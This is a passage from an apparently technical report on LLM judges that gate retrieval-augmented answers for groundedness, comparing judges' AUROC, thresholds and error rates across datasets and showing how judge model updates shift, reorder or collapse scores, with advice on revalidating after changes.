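Adding or subtracting a constant wouldn't convert one judge's threshold into another's either. For 1% false alarms, Llama's threshold is higher than RoBERTa-large's (0.755 against 0.715), but for 10% it is lower (0.360 against 0.445). The threshold also depends on how the judge was trained. When Talukder and Haque trained RoBERTa-large by a different method, its threshold for 2% false alarms rose from 0.640 to 0.815, so a new version of a judge may need a new threshold.

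RoBERTa-large ranked answers best but had the least accurate probabilities. Its scores differed from the actual frequencies by 0.30 on average, compared with 0.04 for Gemma 3 1B. An operator who picks the judge with the highest AUROC therefore can't assume that a score of 0.8 means an 80% probability.

These are small models trained for one narrow task, and a language model produced most of the labels. LLM judges that write out a score may differ from each other by more or less than these models do, but they also use the same scale differently, as the mathematics judges in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* did.

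### Two judges on 1,200 answers

AGO's test of GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o is an example of poor ranking. Zeloni and colleagues took 100 answers from each of the 12 datasets in RAGBench, a public benchmark of questions, documents and answers. They balanced grounded and ungrounded answers where the data allowed. Both judges received the same instructions and all the documents, with a threshold of 0.8.

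The AUROC was 0.603 for GPT-4.1-nano (95% interval 0.570 to 0.634) and 0.783 for GPT-4o (0.756 to 0.807). The intervals don't overlap. At the threshold of 0.8, GPT-4o's MCC was 0.263 higher than GPT-4.1-nano's.

GPT-4.1-nano performed poorly as a judge at every threshold in the sweep described earlier, with an MCC that never rose above 0.17. The formula above gives a similar result. An AUROC of 0.603 corresponds to a best J of about 0.15, and the best MCC in a balanced sample should be about the same. The problem was not apparent from the judge's replies, which were well formed.

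A few hundred labels can be too few to show whether a judge does better than guessing. In an earlier pilot with 300 answers, GPT-4.1-nano had an AUROC of 0.563, with an interval from 0.495 to 0.631. That interval includes 0.5, the value for guessing, but it also fits a judge that is slightly useful. The full test ruled out pure guessing.

The same two judges also rated how relevant the retrieved documents were to the question. The cheaper judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the reference labels, slightly higher than GPT-4o's 0.30. Zeloni and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because RAGBench defines relevance differently from their judge's instructions. But it is a reason not to choose a groundedness judge by its score on another task.

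The reference labels may also make GPT-4o look better than it is. *RAGBench* (2024) used GPT-4 to produce them, and GPT-4o may share some of GPT-4's mistakes. The paper checked the labels against human labels, and on one dataset, DelucionQA, GPT-4 agreed with people on 93% of answers.

The balanced samples also inflate the MCC, which falls when ungrounded answers are rare. In RAGBench's full datasets, hallucinations make up 1% to 20% of the answers.

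Both judges are old, so these figures show how much judges can differ, but not how good the best ones are now. Zeloni and colleagues also quote earlier results from the RAGBench paper, which used the full test sets. Across the 12 datasets, a GPT-3.5 judge had an average AUROC of 0.56 and RAGAS had 0.60. DeBERTa-large, a much smaller model, reached 0.79 after training on RAGBench's data, about the same as GPT-4o's average of 0.77.

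### The same judge on different subjects

GPT-4o's average hides large differences between subjects. The table gives its results on all 12 datasets.

| Dataset | Material | AUROC | MCC at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | web search | 0.859 | 0.618 |
| ExpertQA | specialists' questions | 0.883 | 0.572 |
| TAT-QA | financial reports | 0.829 | 0.563 |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia, several articles | 0.860 | 0.530 |
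| FinQA | financial reports | 0.787 | 0.446 |
| TechQA | technical support | 0.802 | 0.393 |
| CovidQA | research on COVID-19 | 0.769 | 0.388 |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 0.761 | 0.319 |
| PubMedQA | medical abstracts | 0.665 | 0.311 |
| CUAD | legal contracts | 0.620 | 0.199 |
| DelucionQA | car manual | 0.800 | 0.166 |
| EManual | electronics manuals | 0.630 | 0.040 |

With 100 answers per dataset, an MCC near zero has a margin of error of about 0.2, so the exact order means little. But the gap between 0.04 and 0.62 is far too large to be due to chance. An operator who tested GPT-4o on web searches would have expected a useful gate, but on electronics manuals its decisions would have been almost unrelated to the labels.

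The two lowest results are both for product manuals, but they are probably low for different reasons. On DelucionQA the judge ranked answers well, so a different threshold might raise the MCC considerably. On EManual, an AUROC of 0.63 limits the best J to about 0.19, so the operator would do better to look for another judge.

Smaller detectors vary at least as much, and the order in which they finish changes. *RAGognizer* (2026), which introduces a detector of its own, gives the AUROC of several others on four question-answering datasets:

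| Detector | RAGTruth | RAGognize | HaluEval | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.631 | 0.835 | 0.814 | 0.717 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.717 | 0.615 | 0.770 | 0.600 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.919 | 0.658 | 0.770 | 0.609 |

HHEM beats MiniCheck on RAGTruth and loses to it on the other three datasets. LettuceDetect is excellent on RAGTruth, but its makers trained it on RAGTruth's training data. An operator who chose a detector by the RAGTruth column alone would pick LettuceDetect, and could then get performance close to its scores in the third or last column.

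The type of error and the length of the evidence also matter. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five kinds of detector, including an LLM judge. On HaluEval, where the hallucinations are artificial, every detector had an F1 above 0.8, and the best reached 0.996. On collections of naturally occurring errors, none scored above about 0.7. On the paper's own benchmark, every detector's F1 was 0.09 to 0.23 lower when the evidence was longer than 5,000 characters than when it was short. Many of the pharmacy's medicine leaflets would be longer than that.

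F1 can differ between subjects because hallucinations are more common in some than in others. Cherif chose thresholds on one subject and applied them to another. Thresholds from subjects where hallucinations were common gave an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 on similar subjects, but only 0.06 on commonsense questions. In the science questions, 93% of the answers were hallucinated, compared with 2.5% in the commonsense questions. Flagging every answer would have given an F1 of 0.96 and 0.05 respectively, so the difference in F1 shows very little about the thresholds. Error rates for each subject would be more useful.

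Rankings of judges are also unstable in tasks other than groundedness. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on choosing the better of two responses. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on one benchmark and twentieth on another by chance-corrected agreement with the reference labels. The judges' scores were close together on the first benchmark, so part of that drop in rank reflects small differences in score. Yang and colleagues found that replacing a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge with a 32-billion-parameter one raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on one dataset but lowered it from 78% to 77% on another. A larger judge may therefore cost more without making better decisions on the operator's own material.

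### A comparison with a commercial interest

Some companies that sell judges for runtime gates also publish comparisons of them. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana and Mueller, 2025), written for Cleanlab, compares five methods on six datasets, and one of the five is Cleanlab's own.

Cleanlab's product, the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM), combines an LLM's assessment of the answer, the consistency of repeated answers, and the model's probabilities. The other methods compared were a plain LLM judge, HHEM, and two LLMs trained for evaluation, Prometheus 2 and Lynx. TLM and the plain judge both used GPT-4o-mini. The comparison measured AUROC, so it doesn't show whether a threshold chosen for one method would work for another.

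TLM was one of the two best methods on all six datasets, but the ranking of the other methods varied by dataset. The plain judge did better than Prometheus on both sets of financial questions and on DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic. Only TLM and the plain judge were of much use on DROP. Prometheus did better than the plain judge on medical abstracts and on simple explanations of complicated topics, though no method did very well on the explanations. Some methods were hardly better than guessing on some datasets.

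Cleanlab's interest in the result is a reason for caution about TLM's lead. The choice of datasets, prompts and settings can favour one method, although Sardana and Mueller published their code and left out Lynx's results on four datasets it was trained on. The finding that no other method was consistently good helps Cleanlab less directly, and it agrees with the studies above.

The comparison also measured whether answers were correct, not whether they were grounded, so a groundedness judge could score poorly even when it judged groundedness correctly. The underlying models are also old, so the exact ranking is of little use now.

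### Newer judges on planted errors

More recent judges may differ less from one another. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on answers with known errors. Selvam and Ghosh took questions and passages from a public dataset and had an LLM change one important fact in every passage that contained it. For example, a 48% rise in attendance in the US women's basketball league became 35%. The three models answered the questions from the altered passages, and then each judged all the answers against the original passages. An answer of 35% therefore matched the passage the generator had read but contradicted the judge's evidence.

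The main analysis covers 275 questions. About 150 answers from each generator adopted the false claim. The table shows how many of these each judge missed:

| Judge | GPT-5.4's answers | Grok 4.3's answers | Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21.9% | 18.4% | 16.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 22.2% | 20.4% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.6% | 15.0% | 9.4% |

Gemini missed the fewest errors from every generator, including itself. GPT-5.4 and Grok were nearly equal. These differences are much smaller than the gap between the two judges in AGO's test, but a gate on GPT-5.4's answers would still let through 22% of these errors with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 14% with Gemini. The judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, so the differences don't come from a badly chosen threshold.

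The judges missed a third of the errors when an answer gave both the true value and the false one, compared with 15% when it gave only the false value.

The study measures leaks better than false blocks. Its labels record only whether an answer adopted the planted error, while the judges checked for any error. Many answers that avoided the planted error contained another one, or were refusals that made no sense given the original passages. Selvam and Ghosh had people review 25 apparent false alarms, and the judge had been right to flag all of them. We therefore can't tell whether Gemini, which caught more errors, also blocked more good answers.

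### When a new judge changes the winner

A shop or pharmacy often compares two generators, and the choice of judge can decide the result. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a small example from November 2026, a pilot that tests what models do when their reference material covers only part of a question.

Each question has three parts. In one, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the course requires, and whether an average of 70% is enough. The material might cover only the first two parts. Mohammadi wrote five such questions about UK immigration, education and software, and paired each with six different packages of material. This made 30 cases, with 50 covered parts and 40 uncovered ones.

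It is easy to draw a wrong conclusion from many of the incomplete packages. One states that visa applicants must pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same access to healthcare as the main applicant, but not what the surcharge pays for. A model can conclude that paying it makes healthcare free for the whole family, although nothing in the material supports this.

Two generators, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, answered each case five times with each of two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was an advisory assistant and gave it the material. The other prompt also told it to answer only from the material and to point out anything the material didn't cover.

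The judge gave a verdict on each part. The answer handled a covered part correctly if it used only the material, and an uncovered part correctly if it made no claim about it. A separate verdict marked covered parts where the answer was right but added an unsupported claim, which included wording stronger than the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers first, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 then judged the same answers.

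| Generator and prompt | Judge | Uncovered parts with a claim | Covered parts with an added claim | All parts handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, basic | Haiku | 71% | 25% | 54% |
| Haiku, basic | Sonnet | 85% | 56% | 30% |
| Llama, basic | Haiku | 90% | 26% | 44% |
| Llama, basic | Sonnet | 93% | 41% | 32% |
| Haiku, with instruction | Haiku | 0% | 2% | 99% |
| Haiku, with instruction | Sonnet | 2% | 17% | 90% |
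| Llama, with instruction | Haiku | 6% | 8% | 87% |
| Llama, with instruction | Sonnet | 9% | 19% | 81% |

With Haiku as the judge, the added instruction reduced the share of uncovered parts with an invented claim from 71% to zero for one generator and from 90% to 6% for the other. The drop was nearly the same with Sonnet as the judge. The instruction had a small downside for Llama, which then failed to answer 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

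Most of the remaining errors were claims stated more strongly than in the material. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became "No", and a test score that most programmes require became the score needed. The two judges disagreed most about errors like these. With the basic prompt, Sonnet found added claims in 56% of the covered parts of Haiku's answers, while Haiku found them in 25%. For Llama's answers, Sonnet found them in 41% and Haiku in 26%. A gate that blocked every such part would have blocked more than twice as many parts of the same Haiku answers if the judge had been Sonnet instead of Haiku.

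The increase was larger for Haiku's answers than for Llama's, which removed Haiku's lead. With Haiku as the judge, Haiku handled 10 percentage points more of the parts correctly than Llama did with the basic prompt (95% interval 1 to 19). With Sonnet as the judge, Haiku was 2 points behind (11 behind to 8 ahead). Haiku may have favoured its own answers when judging, but the two generators also write differently, and the pilot can't separate these explanations.

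Mohammadi calls the result fragile because the first interval only just excludes zero and the two intervals overlap. With the added instruction, Haiku was still ahead under both judges, by 12 and 9 points. The effect of the instruction was also clear under both judges. A large difference between two generators or prompts is therefore less likely than a small one to depend on the judge.

### What the hand checks found

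Sonnet found more added claims, but that alone doesn't make it more accurate. Mohammadi checked the verdicts by hand in three rounds of 30 parts each, without seeing what the judge had decided.

| Round | Judge | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no verdict for added claims yet | Haiku | 28 of 30 | 0.89 |
| 2: added-claim verdict introduced | Haiku | 18 of 30 | 0.45 |
| 3: clearer rules, prompt with instruction | Haiku | 20 of 30 | 0.52 |
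| 3: same answers | Sonnet | 22 of 30 | 0.61 |

Agreement was high while the judge only had to decide whether the answer addressed a part and whether the material covered it. Both disagreements in the first round involved added claims, which the rules didn't yet mention. Agreement fell sharply once the judge had to look for added claims. An operator who validated the judge in the first round and then refined its instructions would have relied on a kappa of 0.89 that no longer applied.

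The human labels also contained errors. Of the 12 disagreements in the second round, Mohammadi attributes five to labelling mistakes, three to clear misses by the judge, and four to borderline wording. In the third round, Haiku missed three strengthened answers, and Mohammadi wrongly flagged three close paraphrases. Sonnet agreed with the labels on only two more parts than Haiku, which is far too few to show that it is the better judge.

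The pilot also has only 30 cases. One person wrote the cases and the rules and did all the labeling. Both judges are Claude models, so a judge from another company might disagree with both. The third-round answers all came from the prompt with the added instruction, so the hand checks also don't show which judge was closer to the truth on the basic prompt, where Haiku's lead disappeared.

### Same model, different method

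Mohammadi also scored 20 of the hand-labelled responses with RAGAS faithfulness, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as its model. Fifteen of them contained at least one unsupported claim and five contained none. Mohammadi's own judge, which used the same model with different instructions, agreed with the labels on 19 of 20.

RAGAS scored every response below 1, so requiring a score of 1 would block all 20, including the 5 clean responses as well as the 15 with invented claims. Lowering the threshold couldn't separate the two groups either, because some clean responses scored no higher than some with invented claims.

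The cause is that RAGAS counted advice, sums based on figures in the material and statements such as "I don't have that information" as claims, and marked them as unsupported because they don't appear in the material. A response that admits a gap can therefore score as badly as one that invents something to fill it. Mohammadi concludes that RAGAS is the wrong measure when the material is incomplete, but doesn't regard this as a fault in RAGAS, which measures whether a response stays within its context.

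Twenty responses are too few to estimate how often this happens. But a pharmacy whose leaflets don't cover every question would have the same problem, and replacing the model inside RAGAS with a stronger one might not solve it. The pharmacy would need a judge instructed to treat an admission of missing information as correct.

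## New versions of the same judge

Suppose the pharmacy keeps its generator, prompts and threshold of 0.8, but replaces the judge model with the next version from the same company, which may only require changing a model name in the software. An instruction such as "give 1 if the evidence fully supports the answer" doesn't specify how much support is enough or which flaws should lower the score by 0.1 or 0.5. How a model handles those cases depends on its training, which differs between versions. The pharmacy's false-block rate of 10% and leak rate of 20% therefore apply only to the old version.

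The pharmacy may not know that its judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) warns that a provider's new version, or a change to its prompt or policy, can alter a judge's scores without notice. In one of Mohammadi's early tests, one case got the same result in nine of ten runs on one day and the opposite result in all three runs six days later, even with random word choice turned off. That test also involved a generator, so the judge may not have been the cause.

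### Shift, reordering and collapse

Zhang and Yang describe three ways an update can change a judge's scores. In their model, the judge rates an answer on several criteria, multiplies each rating by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total into a score:

score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

Here the z's are the ratings, the w's are the weights, b is the constant, and g is the conversion, which always turns a higher total into a higher score. Changing b moves every score in the same direction and keeps the answers in order, but changing the relative weights can reorder them. If g becomes nearly flat, very different totals produce almost the same score.

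The table shows a made-up example of each, with six of the pharmacy's answers.

| Answer | Old version | Shift | Reordering | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, grounded | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| B, grounded | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| C, grounded | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| D, grounded | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| E, ungrounded | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| F, ungrounded | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

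With the old version, a threshold of 0.8 delivers the four grounded answers and blocks the other two. After the shift, the same threshold also blocks C and D. Lowering it to 0.7 restores all the old decisions.

After the reordering, a threshold of 0.8 blocks B and delivers E. Lowering it to 0.7 delivers both, while raising it to 0.89 blocks E but also D. No threshold separates the grounded answers from the ungrounded ones, because E now scores higher than two of the grounded answers.

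After the collapse, the gate delivers every answer at a threshold of 0.8 and blocks every answer at any threshold above 0.85, so no threshold can separate grounded answers from ungrounded ones.

Converting old scores into new ones can't undo a change in how the judge ranks answers either. Suppose the judge separately rates how well an answer's numbers and qualifiers match the evidence. One answer gets 1.0 for numbers and 0.6 for qualifiers, and another gets 0.6 and 1.0. The old version weights the two ratings equally, so both answers score 0.8. If the new version gives numbers three quarters of the weight, the first answer scores 0.9 and the second 0.7, and no conversion table can turn 0.8 into both.

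A new version that reorders the answers may rank them better, but the pharmacy then has to score its labelled answers again and use the results to choose a new threshold.

### Three updates on 348 research proposals

Zhang and Yang tested updates in three families of open models: Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, Gemma 3 to 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2. They fixed each model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its output) so that a provider could not silently change the model. They also preregistered the study, fixing the prompts, analysis code and decision rules for each stage before collecting any judge output from that stage.

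The judges rated 348 machine-learning research proposals, which came from conference submissions and already had reviewers' scores. A test set of 48 included 12 proposals chosen as sound and 12 chosen as flawed. The other 300 were more typical.

The table covers these more typical proposals. It gives the average change, expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Kendall's tau compares two rankings. A tau of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. Ratings vary from run to run, so the table also gives tau for two runs of the same version.

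| Update | Average change | Tau, old against new | Tau, same version twice (old; new) | Pairs with equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 0.70; 0.68 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 0.70; 0.82 | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 0.34; 0.76 | 86% |

Qwen's update mostly shifted the scores as a whole. The order of the proposals changed only slightly more between versions than between two runs of the same version. The score changes for individual proposals had a correlation of only 0.25 between repeated measurements, so much of the remaining variation was probably noise.

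Even a shift in scores is easy to correct badly. Zhang and Yang fitted a simple formula to convert old Qwen scores into new ones. When they fitted it on 40 to 80 randomly chosen proposals, it typically removed at least about three quarters of the average difference on the remaining proposals. When they used 24 proposals from the special test set, it overcorrected and left a slightly larger difference than before. An operator who adjusts a threshold after an update should therefore base the adjustment on typical answers.

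Gemma's average change was small because larger changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, but 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the top third. Adjusting a gate's threshold by the average change would therefore move it in the wrong direction for most proposals.

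Zhang and Yang present this reversal as evidence of a reordering. The reversal isn't enough by itself, because a judge that used more of the scale would also score weak proposals lower and strong ones higher. The fall in tau is better evidence. So are the changes in individual proposals' scores, because they were repeatable, with a correlation of 0.81, and the best straight-line conversion from old scores to new reduced their spread by less than 8%.

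The reordering seems to have been an improvement. Of the six judges, Gemma 4 agreed most closely with the reviewers on which proposals were sound, with a rank correlation of 0.59, against 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. An operator could have good reason to adopt Gemma 4, but would need to set a new threshold for it.

The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the 300 proposals the same score. It was more lenient on average, but the average is not very informative for a judge that hardly distinguishes between proposals. Zhang and Yang report that 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed, though their later comparison with repeated runs implies about 34%. With so many equal scores, which proposals reach the top 30% depends heavily on how the software breaks ties.

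The software around the judge showed no sign of a fault. Every reply contained a valid score, and the written reasons were specific to each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked the new version only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones (8.75 against 8.0 on average), whereas the old version had found slightly fewer in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. So the new model could still detect some differences in quality, but its scores didn't reflect them.

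Changing how randomly the judge chose its words made almost no difference to the collapse. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning helped somewhat, but the scores were still much less spread out than the old version's. On the test set, the share of proposals with the most common score fell from about 90% to between 50% and 73%, depending on the randomness setting. An operator who finds a collapse could try another prompt, but would need to measure the error rates again before using it.

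### The same updates on computer code

The collapse didn't appear when the same six models reviewed code. Zhang and Yang used 48 short Python programs, half of them correct and half with an inserted bug.

| Update | Average change on code | Tau, old against new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.08 more lenient, could be chance | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.19 stricter, could be chance | 0.67 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.79 more lenient | not reported |

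The new Mistral's most common score accounted for only 31% of its ratings, and it separated correct programs from faulty ones almost as well as the old version had. But its average score rose from 5.04 to 6.83, so a gate with a threshold of 6 would have passed many more programs. In this case, a new threshold could have corrected most of the problem. Qwen, which had changed clearly on proposals, barely changed on programs.

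An update can therefore be harmless for one task and ruinous for another, even with the same pair of models.

### Are newer judges stricter?

Qwen's update shows that a newer version of an LLM judge isn't always harsher. People who use these judges often expect it to be, perhaps because a more capable model should find more faults.

Zhang and Yang also tested two pairs of commercial models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the 48 test proposals and 0.73 stricter on 220 others. DeepSeek's "pro" model was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than its "flash" model on the test proposals, but "pro" is a more capable model in the same range, not a newer release.

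With a cut-off of 6, the two GPT versions made different decisions on 33% of the 220 proposals. Converting the old scores with a formula fitted on the test set reduced this to 19%. Adjusting for an update that looks like a simple shift in scores may therefore still leave many decisions different, partly because the scores also vary from run to run. Zhang and Yang propose checking with about 200 judge calls before any switch.

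*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports a larger preregistered test, in which 12 models marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of older and newer versions, and each model marked every essay three times. The table compares their marks with human marks, using correlation and a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

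| Update | Average change in marks | Correlation with human marks | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.32 → 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.36 → 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 0.36 → 0.35 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.18 → 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.38 → 0.38 |

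All five changes were too large to be due to chance. Three updates made the marking stricter and two made it more lenient. Claude Sonnet first became more lenient and then much stricter, so an operator couldn't have predicted the second change from the first.

Sonnet 4.6's scores were lower than Sonnet 4.5's by the equivalent of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. A drop of 0.10 would quadruple the pharmacy's false blocks. Correlation, which ignores uniform shifts, hardly changed, and an operator who chose judges by correlation would have seen Sonnet 4.6 as a slight improvement.

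Weighted kappa, which measures a judge's agreement with people, clearly changed in four of the five pairs, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that updates would change a judge's strictness but not this agreement. An operator who tracked weighted kappa could therefore notice some updates, but couldn't tell from it whether the new version was stricter or more lenient.

Human marks for 100 essays were enough to correct the average. Adjusting Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately in this way almost eliminated the false 133-point drop, and the remaining error was usually within 13 points. Individual marks improved much less. Across the judges, an adjustment based on 100 human marks reduced the typical error on a single essay only from 191 points to 160. This correction could fix a release gate that compares averages, but it would help a runtime gate less.

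Keeping the old version isn't always possible. The provider withdrew Sunkavalli's access to Sonnet 4 during the study. All the models also ran on one company's servers, so changes in the software that runs them may have contributed to the differences.

### Stable accuracy, different verdicts

Some updates change a judge's average accuracy very little. Yang and colleagues tested four successive releases of MiniMax, a commercial model, as judges choosing the better of two responses on three datasets. None of the nine comparisons between consecutive releases showed a reliable change in accuracy, and the largest difference was 2.2 percentage points.

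Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to the one with 4 billion brought reliable gains. It raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on one dataset and also helped on another. Further increases in size brought smaller and less consistent gains. These models differ in size rather than being updates of one another, but an operator may make the same kind of switch.

Individual verdicts can be unstable even when the average is stable. The newest MiniMax release changed 14.7% of its choices when Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the two responses. Accuracy also stays the same if an update corrects ten old mistakes and introduces ten new ones. For the pharmacy, the new mistakes could mean that ten customers who had been getting good answers now get a standard message.

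Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, counted such changes. They had judges grade from 0 to 3 how well a passage answered a search query, using two fixed prompts, and compared the grades with human ones. With the direct prompt, the judge grades the whole passage. With the question-based prompt, the query is broken into smaller questions, the judge rates how well the passage answers each one, and the ratings are combined. The table shows the share of grades that exactly matched the human grade on one of the two datasets.

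| Update | Direct prompt | Question-based prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini → GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% → 35.6% | 39.0% → 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash → 3.8 Flash | 45.0% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 52.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen3 8B | 58.1% → 42.8% | 47.9% → 15.2% |
| Qwen3 8B → Qwen3.5 9B | 42.8% → 36.1% | 15.2% → 56.4% |

Moving to GPT-5 Mini made the judge much worse with the direct prompt but better with the question-based one. The latest Qwen update followed the same pattern. An update can therefore help or harm depending on the prompt, and splitting the task into smaller questions doesn't reliably prevent the harm.

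With the direct prompt, GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of the passages that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly. The reported loss was 28.0%, and the equivalent figure for the small Gemini update was 2.3%. Yu and colleagues describe the 28.0% as a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades, but it must be a share of all the passages. Otherwise the loss would be too small to explain why the share of exact matches fell by more than 20 points.

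Yu and colleagues also had an LLM classify the errors of successive Gemini Flash versions. With the question-based prompt, the newer version was too strict in about a third of the lost grades, and in 14% it gave too much credit to a passing mention of the topic. In another 18%, its written reasoning was sound but its final grade contradicted it. The classifier was itself a Gemini model, though a manual check of 50 cases supported its categories.

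### What carries over to groundedness

None of these four studies scores groundedness. The closest material in the study by Yang and colleagues is a set of 200 answers about technical support. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) explain that the judges and human raters compared such answers with a reference answer rather than with the evidence. The largest Qwen3 judge matched the human labels less often than the smallest (53.0% versus 59.5%), but the margins of error overlap.

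The sizes of the changes are unlikely to carry over. Rating a research proposal means weighing its methods, evidence and originality, and two versions of a judge can reasonably weigh them differently. Checking a claim against a leaflet is narrower, so two versions should differ less in how they rank answers. The code reviews partly support this, because each program either had the bug or didn't, and the two Qwen versions ranked the programs almost identically. But that test contained many easy comparisons between correct and faulty programs, which also raises tau.

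A groundedness judge also receives the evidence, so differences in what two versions already know should matter less. Zhang and Yang tested a similar idea by giving both versions the same list of facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap between Qwen and Gemma versions by only 0.06 standard deviations on average, which could be chance. Irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much. But the lists covered only about 5% of the flaws reviewers had found, so they may have omitted what the judges needed.

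The risk of a shift or collapse applies to groundedness scores too, because the same kind of model produces them. The new Mistral could find defects and still give nearly every proposal the same score, and a groundedness judge could likewise detect an unsupported claim and still return a score of 0.85. A claim-by-claim judge avoids this failure because software calculates the final score, but small changes in its verdicts add up across the claims in an answer. Suppose an update raises the share of supported claims it wrongly rejects from 2% to 4%. If the gate requires every claim to pass and the errors are independent, it will block 18% of sound five-claim answers instead of 10%.

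Cheng and colleagues provide some direct evidence. To choose judges for their groundedness test, they compared several models' yes-or-no verdicts with human labels on 320 answers. They tried an original prompt and a slightly revised one. Their published precision and recall imply that 252 answers were grounded and 68 were not, which is enough to calculate both error rates.

| Update | Prompt | False-block rate | Leak rate |
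|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → 2.5 Flash | revised | 5% → 17% | 90% → 51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro → 2.5 Pro | original | 1% → 8% | 85% → 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro → 2.5 Pro | revised | 7% → 17% | 82% → 54% |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | original | 12% → 7% | 71% → 72% |

The newer Gemini models were stricter than the older ones. GPT-5 blocked fewer grounded answers than GPT-4o and let through about as many ungrounded ones. The test had only 68 ungrounded answers, so the share each judge let through has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points.

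Gemini 2.5 Flash was the better judge of the two Flash models, with a Youden's J of 0.32, compared with 0.05 for the other. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 75.9% compared with 76.9%, so an operator who looked only at accuracy would have kept the other model, which let through nine in ten ungrounded answers.

The revised prompt also had opposite effects on different models. It made GPT-5 much stricter, raising false blocks from 7% to 27% and cutting leaks from 72% to 32%. It made Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient, with false blocks falling from 10% to 5% and leaks rising from 66% to 90%. A prompt tuned for one version may therefore need tuning again for the next.

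## Noticing a change and measuring again

The pharmacy's error rates apply only to the generator, judge, threshold and questions it tested, so the pharmacy needs a way to notice when any of these changes and to measure again without starting over.

### What ends a measurement

| Change | Can the pharmacy reuse its labelled answers? |
|---|---|
| New generator model | No, the new model writes different answers |
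| New system prompt | No, for the same reason |
| New retrieval method | No, both the evidence and the answers change |
| New subject area, such as medicines for pets | No, the old answers don't cover it |
| New judge version | Yes, the new judge can score them |
| New judge prompt | Yes, unless the definition of "grounded" has changed too |

A human label applies to an answer and its evidence, so it stays valid when only the judge changes. Testing a new judge therefore takes much less work than testing a new generator.

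Small edits count as changes. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, a small Qwen model met the citation and content requirements in 26 of 30 retrieval cases, but in only 9 after some general-purpose rules were added to the user prompt. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends recording the prompt and model versions with every test result, and testing again before adopting an update. Without this record, the pharmacy can't tell which combination its error rates apply to.

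The questions can also change when nobody has edited anything, for example when a new medicine goes on sale. An unchanged judge may then agree less with people because it is judging different material. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) call this "judge drift" in *PromptOps*, but other papers use the term for a judge that has itself changed.

### Before a judge may block

Zeloni and colleagues require a validation test before a judge can influence decisions in AGO, their release gate. The labelled set must have:

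- at least 30 cases for a first check, and at least 100 for a test that decisions can rely on
- at least 30% of its cases in the smaller class, whether grounded or ungrounded
- some deliberately borderline cases
- labels from two people who work independently and then settle their disagreements.

A new judge starts in review mode. It may block answers only after its confidence intervals are narrow enough and their lower ends are high enough. The operator sets both limits. The validation report expires when the operator changes the judge's model, version or provider.

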